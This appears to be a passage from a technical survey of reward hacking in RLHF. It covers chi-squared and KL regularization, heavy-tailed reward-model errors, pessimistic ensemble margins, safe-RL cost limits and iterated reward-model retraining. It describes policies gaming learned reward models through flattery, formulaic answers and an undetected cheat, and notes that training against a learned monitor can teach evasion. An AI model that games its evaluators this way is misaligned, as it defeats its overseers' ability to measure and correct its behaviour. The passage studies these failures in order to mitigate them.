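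The list of penalties had to keep changing, and the counselling run produced 20 over its 200 steps. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of entering the list, and their penalties expired. Common habits persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed and the list tended to grow. At the end of the run, the average reply from the policy trained without penalties triggered more than four of the 20, while the average reply from the penalized policy triggered fewer than two.

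Both runs used the same reward model, but the penalized run also used judgements from two other language models, so the comparison tests the added information as well as the new formulation. Neither run used a cap or a constraint. Relying on learned judges is also risky because training against a learned monitor can teach a model to evade it.

The researchers also tried to fix the reward model. They collected about 15,000 pairs in which one response avoided the discovered habits and the other showed at least one, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons was 78.6%, against 78.5% for the original. When they trained a policy on the new model alone, the policy's score kept rising while counselling quality rose and then fell, as before. When they repeated the penalized training with the new model, most of the habits Dynalize found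 were different from the original ones.

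## What must be added to a constraint for it to resist exploitation?

A threshold on the learned reward doesn't limit the reward model's error on the trained policy's outputs. Researchers have tried to reduce that error by keeping the policy close to its starting point, by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from the score, and by retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. Most of their tests use the learned reward as the objective. The uncertainty margin has also worked in constraints, but those results come from robotics, where the system can observe its true costs.

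### Staying where the score is informative

Developers usually choose a proxy because it tracks what they want on familiar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalizes this by calling a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with true quality over the starting policy's outputs is r > 0. In this part of the section, r is a correlation, not a reward. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that optimizes the proxy has lower true quality than the starting policy.

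In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive much as people do. But cars trained only to maximize average speed block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues limit such behaviour with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), minus 1.

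KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much less than χ² when a very rare response becomes much more common. Suppose a response's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, while the other responses keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence is then 0.08 nats, while χ² is about 100.

Let p be the gain in average learned reward over the starting policy and q the gain in true quality, each measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

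q ≥ ( p − √(1 − r²)·√χ² ) / r.

The proof splits the learned reward into r times true quality plus √(1 − r²) times a residual uncorrelated with quality under the starting policy. A policy at a given χ² can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations. The residual can therefore account for at most √(1 − r²)·√χ² of the gain p, and the rest must come from quality.

Maximizing this lower bound leads to the training problem

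maximize L(π) − σ√(1 − r²)·√χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the learned reward under the starting policy. The penalty weight is zero for a perfect proxy, 0.6σ at r = 0.8 and 0.87σ at r = 0.5.

The inequality holds for any policy that sticks to outputs the starting policy can produce, whichever reward drives its training. It therefore also applies when a policy maximizes a task reward subject to a threshold, and it shows what the constraint lacks. The threshold fixes p, and true quality can't fall below its starting level as long as

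χ² ≤ p² / (1 − r²).

In one example of the Gaussian model, quality and error are independent, each with variance 1, so r is 0.71. The task reward is T = −Q with weight β, and the average score must be 1 point above the starting policy's. The limit on χ² is then exactly 1.

| Task pressure β | Average quality | χ² | Quality guaranteed by the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
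| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.72 | −0.31 |
| 2 | −0.50 | 11.2 | −2.34 |

With the threshold alone, quality falls below its starting level once β passes 1. If training also had to keep χ² at or below 1, no amount of task pressure could push quality below its starting level. But the policy could hardly change, since best-of-3 sampling already has a χ² of 0.8. A more accurate reward model allows a higher limit. At r = 0.99 and a gain of one standard deviation, the limit is about 50, roughly the χ² of best-of-100 sampling.

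### Occupancy measures and experiments

For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by their occupancy measures, the share of time each policy spends in each state taking each action, rather than by their action probabilities, because small changes in each action can add up. In their blood-glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the starting policy in every decision, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot answering one prompt, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

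They trained policies on flawed proxies in five environments. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, and the glucose proxy put saving money on insulin ahead of health. In the gridworld, a robot could stand in a sprinkler that made every tomato plant look watered. The language-model test used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

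| Environment | Starting policy | Proxy alone | With KL penalty on actions | With χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Applying the penalty to occupancy seems to matter more than the choice of divergence. In the glucose test, a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9, nearly as good as χ², and in the pandemic test the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on the states visited. In the language-model test, where occupancy makes no difference, χ² did only slightly better than KL. Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward, which developers wouldn't have, to pick the best penalty weight for each method.

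None of these experiments used the proxy as a constraint, so the combination in the Gaussian example is untested. The behaviour-supported regularization described earlier is also untested with the proxy as a constraint.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward function that has correlation r with the proxy. Finding that function sounds difficult, but it has an exact formula, and the problem reduces to

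maximize r·p − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − p²).

The p² appears because the part of the policy's movement that raised the proxy can't also count as movement in a direction that leaves the proxy unchanged. This bound is at least as tight as the earlier one. In the first row of the Gaussian table, it guarantees 0.23 instead of 0.19, though both bounds reach zero at the same χ².

In all five environments, the new method had better worst-case reward than the earlier method and a competitive true reward. The new method trains on worst-case reward, so its advantage on that measure is partly expected. A fairer test used 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. The new method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

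Part of the improvement came from estimating probability ratios more accurately. Both methods estimate these ratios with a second network, and Liu and colleagues found that the original implementation had trained it too little. Training it longer, with no other change, made the older method visit fewer states that the starting policy never reaches. The correlation r is still a weak point because they have no principled way to choose it. They searched over several values and chose ones from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the environment. They too used the proxy only as an objective.

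### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, while their true quality is no better than that policy's.

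Suppose one response in a billion scores above 1,000 because of an extreme error. A policy that raises this share to 0.2% gains at least 2 points on average at a KL divergence of 0.03 nats, compared with 1 nat for the same gain in the Gaussian model. With a more extreme error, the policy needs a smaller share to get the same gain, and with heavy tails there is always a more extreme error.

A tiny share of vastly overrated responses can therefore raise the average enough to satisfy the constraint. In the example, the other 99.8% of responses can then be optimized for the task reward, and the overrated ones add little to the KL term. A χ² limit would detect them, because χ² is about 4,000 here. The inequality of Laidlaw and colleagues requires only finite variances, not light tails.

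A per-response constraint blocks this kind of offsetting but can still fail when errors are large. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that samples from the starting policy and keeps only responses that score above a cutoff, which they suggest as a model of an agent that picks acceptable actions at random. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the kept responses falls back to the starting policy's average as the cutoff rises, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality.

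A made-up case shows the effect without task pressure. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right except on one response in a thousand, chosen at random, which it overrates by 10 points.

| Cutoff | Average quality of responses that pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 0.13 |

At a cutoff of 2, good responses far outnumber overrated ones, but at 4, good responses are so rare that nearly every response that passes is overrated. In this example, raising the cutoff would eventually help once it passed 10, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, some will exceed any cutoff.

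A cap on each score, like the soft cap described earlier, prevents the worst of this. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap works poorly when true quality is itself heavy-tailed, as with stock-trading profits, because the system then ignores huge gains and losses.

Current reward models may not have this weakness. Besides sampling scores, Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a 7-billion-parameter reward model overrates. Inserting the best sequence they found into 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every sequence, so more extreme errors may exist. They also didn't train a model with a constraint, so the conclusions about constraints are based on mathematics rather than experiments.

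### Subtracting a margin for uncertainty

Developers can also make the constraint pessimistic by requiring the estimated reward minus a margin to reach the threshold, or the estimated cost plus a margin to stay below the limit. The margin should be large where the model is likely to be wrong. The high-confidence constraints of Chittepu and colleagues include a margin for sampling error but not for the cost model's mistakes. To cover those mistakes, developers need an estimate of the model's uncertainty about each response.

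Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against either the lowest of the five scores or their average minus a multiple of their variance. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied the true scores. In some tests, a quarter of the preference labels were wrong.

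With best-of-n sampling, neither pessimistic score led to any overoptimization up to 12,500 responses per prompt, but the plain average of the five reward models did when labels were noisy. With PPO, pessimism alone reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

An ensemble constraint works if at least one of its models doesn't overrate the response. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models often share errors. They pretrained five language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times on human preference data. The 25 reward models for each task had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when the researchers used one model to choose among several responses, models from the same pretraining run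 rated the chosen response higher than models from other runs did.

Ensembles with different pretraining runs therefore worked better, and both kinds beat a single model. Neither kind stopped all exploitation. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Every model in the ensemble scored these habits highly, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' language-model test, an ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the starting policy.

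Preference scores have an arbitrary zero point, so each model can add its own constant for every prompt, which would make the lowest of five scores meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. A pessimistic constraint needs a similar fix, because the constants would otherwise inflate the disagreement it measures.

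*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* offers a formula for the size of the margin. In it, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) imagine an adversary who can make the reward worse than the ensemble suggests, but pays a price for straying from it. If s is a member's score and β is now the weight on the KL term, the resulting pessimistic reward is

−β · ln( average over members of e^(−s/β) ).

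The pessimistic reward approaches the average score when β is large and the lowest score when β is near zero. If the uncertainty is normal with variance σ², it equals the average minus σ²/(2β). Suppose eight of ten models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2, which passes a threshold of 0.5, but the pessimistic reward at β = 1 is −0.46, which fails.

Hahami and colleagues derive this for the objective formulation and report no experiments. Under a constraint, training multiplies the learned reward by λ, and the same reasoning gives a margin of λσ²/(2β) in units of the learned reward. The margin must therefore grow when the multiplier rises or the KL term weakens, as happens under high task pressure. A fixed margin chosen before training would be too small, much as a fixed threshold was in the Gaussian model. The formula also depends on an accurate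 variance estimate, but with five models the estimate is typically off by about 71%.

In the five-response example, a margin based on disagreement among the reward models excludes the undetected cheat only if the models disagree about it enough. The cheat has an average score of 0.7 and the strong honest response has 0.6. If the models disagree by 0.2 about the cheat and by 0.05 about the honest response, subtracting the disagreement leaves 0.5 and 0.55. A per-response threshold of 0.55 then rejects the cheat and accepts the honest response, though the old threshold of 0.6 would reject both. If the models all overrate the cheat by similar amounts and disagree about it by only 0.05, its adjusted score is 0.65 and it passes.

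### Pessimistic cost limits for robots

Research on safe reinforcement learning has tested a pessimistic constraint with a task reward pushing against it. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for training simulated robots that see through a camera. The system learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, then samples several versions of the model that fit the data. It simulates the policy in each version and applies the constraint to the highest estimated cost. It also uses the highest estimate of the task reward, which encourages the robot to explore. The method met the cost limit on all six Safety Gym tasks tested.

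Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, went further and kept the robot within its limit throughout learning. Their method starts with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on old data, that is already safe. It adds a penalty for uncertainty to the predicted cost of every step, based on the disagreement among several neural networks. Before each action, the robot checks whether

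cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then switching to the cautious policy

is below the budget. If not, the cautious policy takes over at once. The check makes up for the underestimated future costs that mislead other safe agents.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method keeps every episode within the budget. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the world behaves smoothly and that the uncertainty estimates are accurate. In all five simulated tasks with changed physics, the method stayed within the budget throughout training and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within its budget and ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

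These results show that a pessimistic constraint can withstand a strong task reward. However, each drive also corrected the robot's cost estimates. A reward model gets no such correction when a language model exploits its errors, so the margin would shrink only if people labelled the new outputs.

### Retraining the reward model on new outputs

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests how much such labels help. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the preference-training procedure four times. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policies could change a lot.

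Overoptimization shrank with each round. The first-round policy collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, and its gold score fell below zero. In the fourth round, policies that started afresh kept positive gold scores even beyond that divergence. For most versions of the method, gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four.

The best version trained each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far. By the fourth round it had four times as much data, and more data is known to reduce overoptimization. But versions that kept the amount of data fixed also did much better than the first round, including one that used only the newest 1,000 pairs. Labels on the current policy's outputs therefore help even when the amount of data doesn't grow. Combining the old and new reward models into an ensemble did no better than using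 the newest one, at least with the smaller models.

Where the policy starts each round also matters. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Apparently, a better reward model can't easily correct a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one.

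Retraining the learned reward failed for Baldo and colleagues, but their new training pairs covered only habits they had already found. Wolf and colleagues instead collected fresh judgements of whatever the policy produced. Both groups used the learned reward only as an objective. The closest test with a constraint is the three-round training of Dai and colleagues, who did no comparison run with a frozen cost model.

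With a constraint, each new reward model needs a new threshold, because its scores may have a different zero point and scale. The labels also have to cover the right responses. The five-response example shows how the errors come to light, assuming that labels fully correct the scores of whatever the policy produces and that training has no KL term:

| Round | Average constraint of 0.6 | True quality | Per-response constraint of 0.6 | True quality |
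|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Undetected cheat | 0 | Undetected cheat | 0 |
| 2 | Half caught cheat, half flattery | 0.2 | Strong honest | 0.6 |
| 3 | Strong honest | 0.6 | Strong honest | 0.6 |

The average constraint takes longer because the policy doesn't produce flattery until the first cheat stops working, so nobody labels flattery in round 1. With millions of possible responses instead of five, many more errors could stay hidden until the first is corrected. If the labellers can't tell the undetected cheat from honest work, its score stays at 0.7 and the policy keeps producing it in every round.
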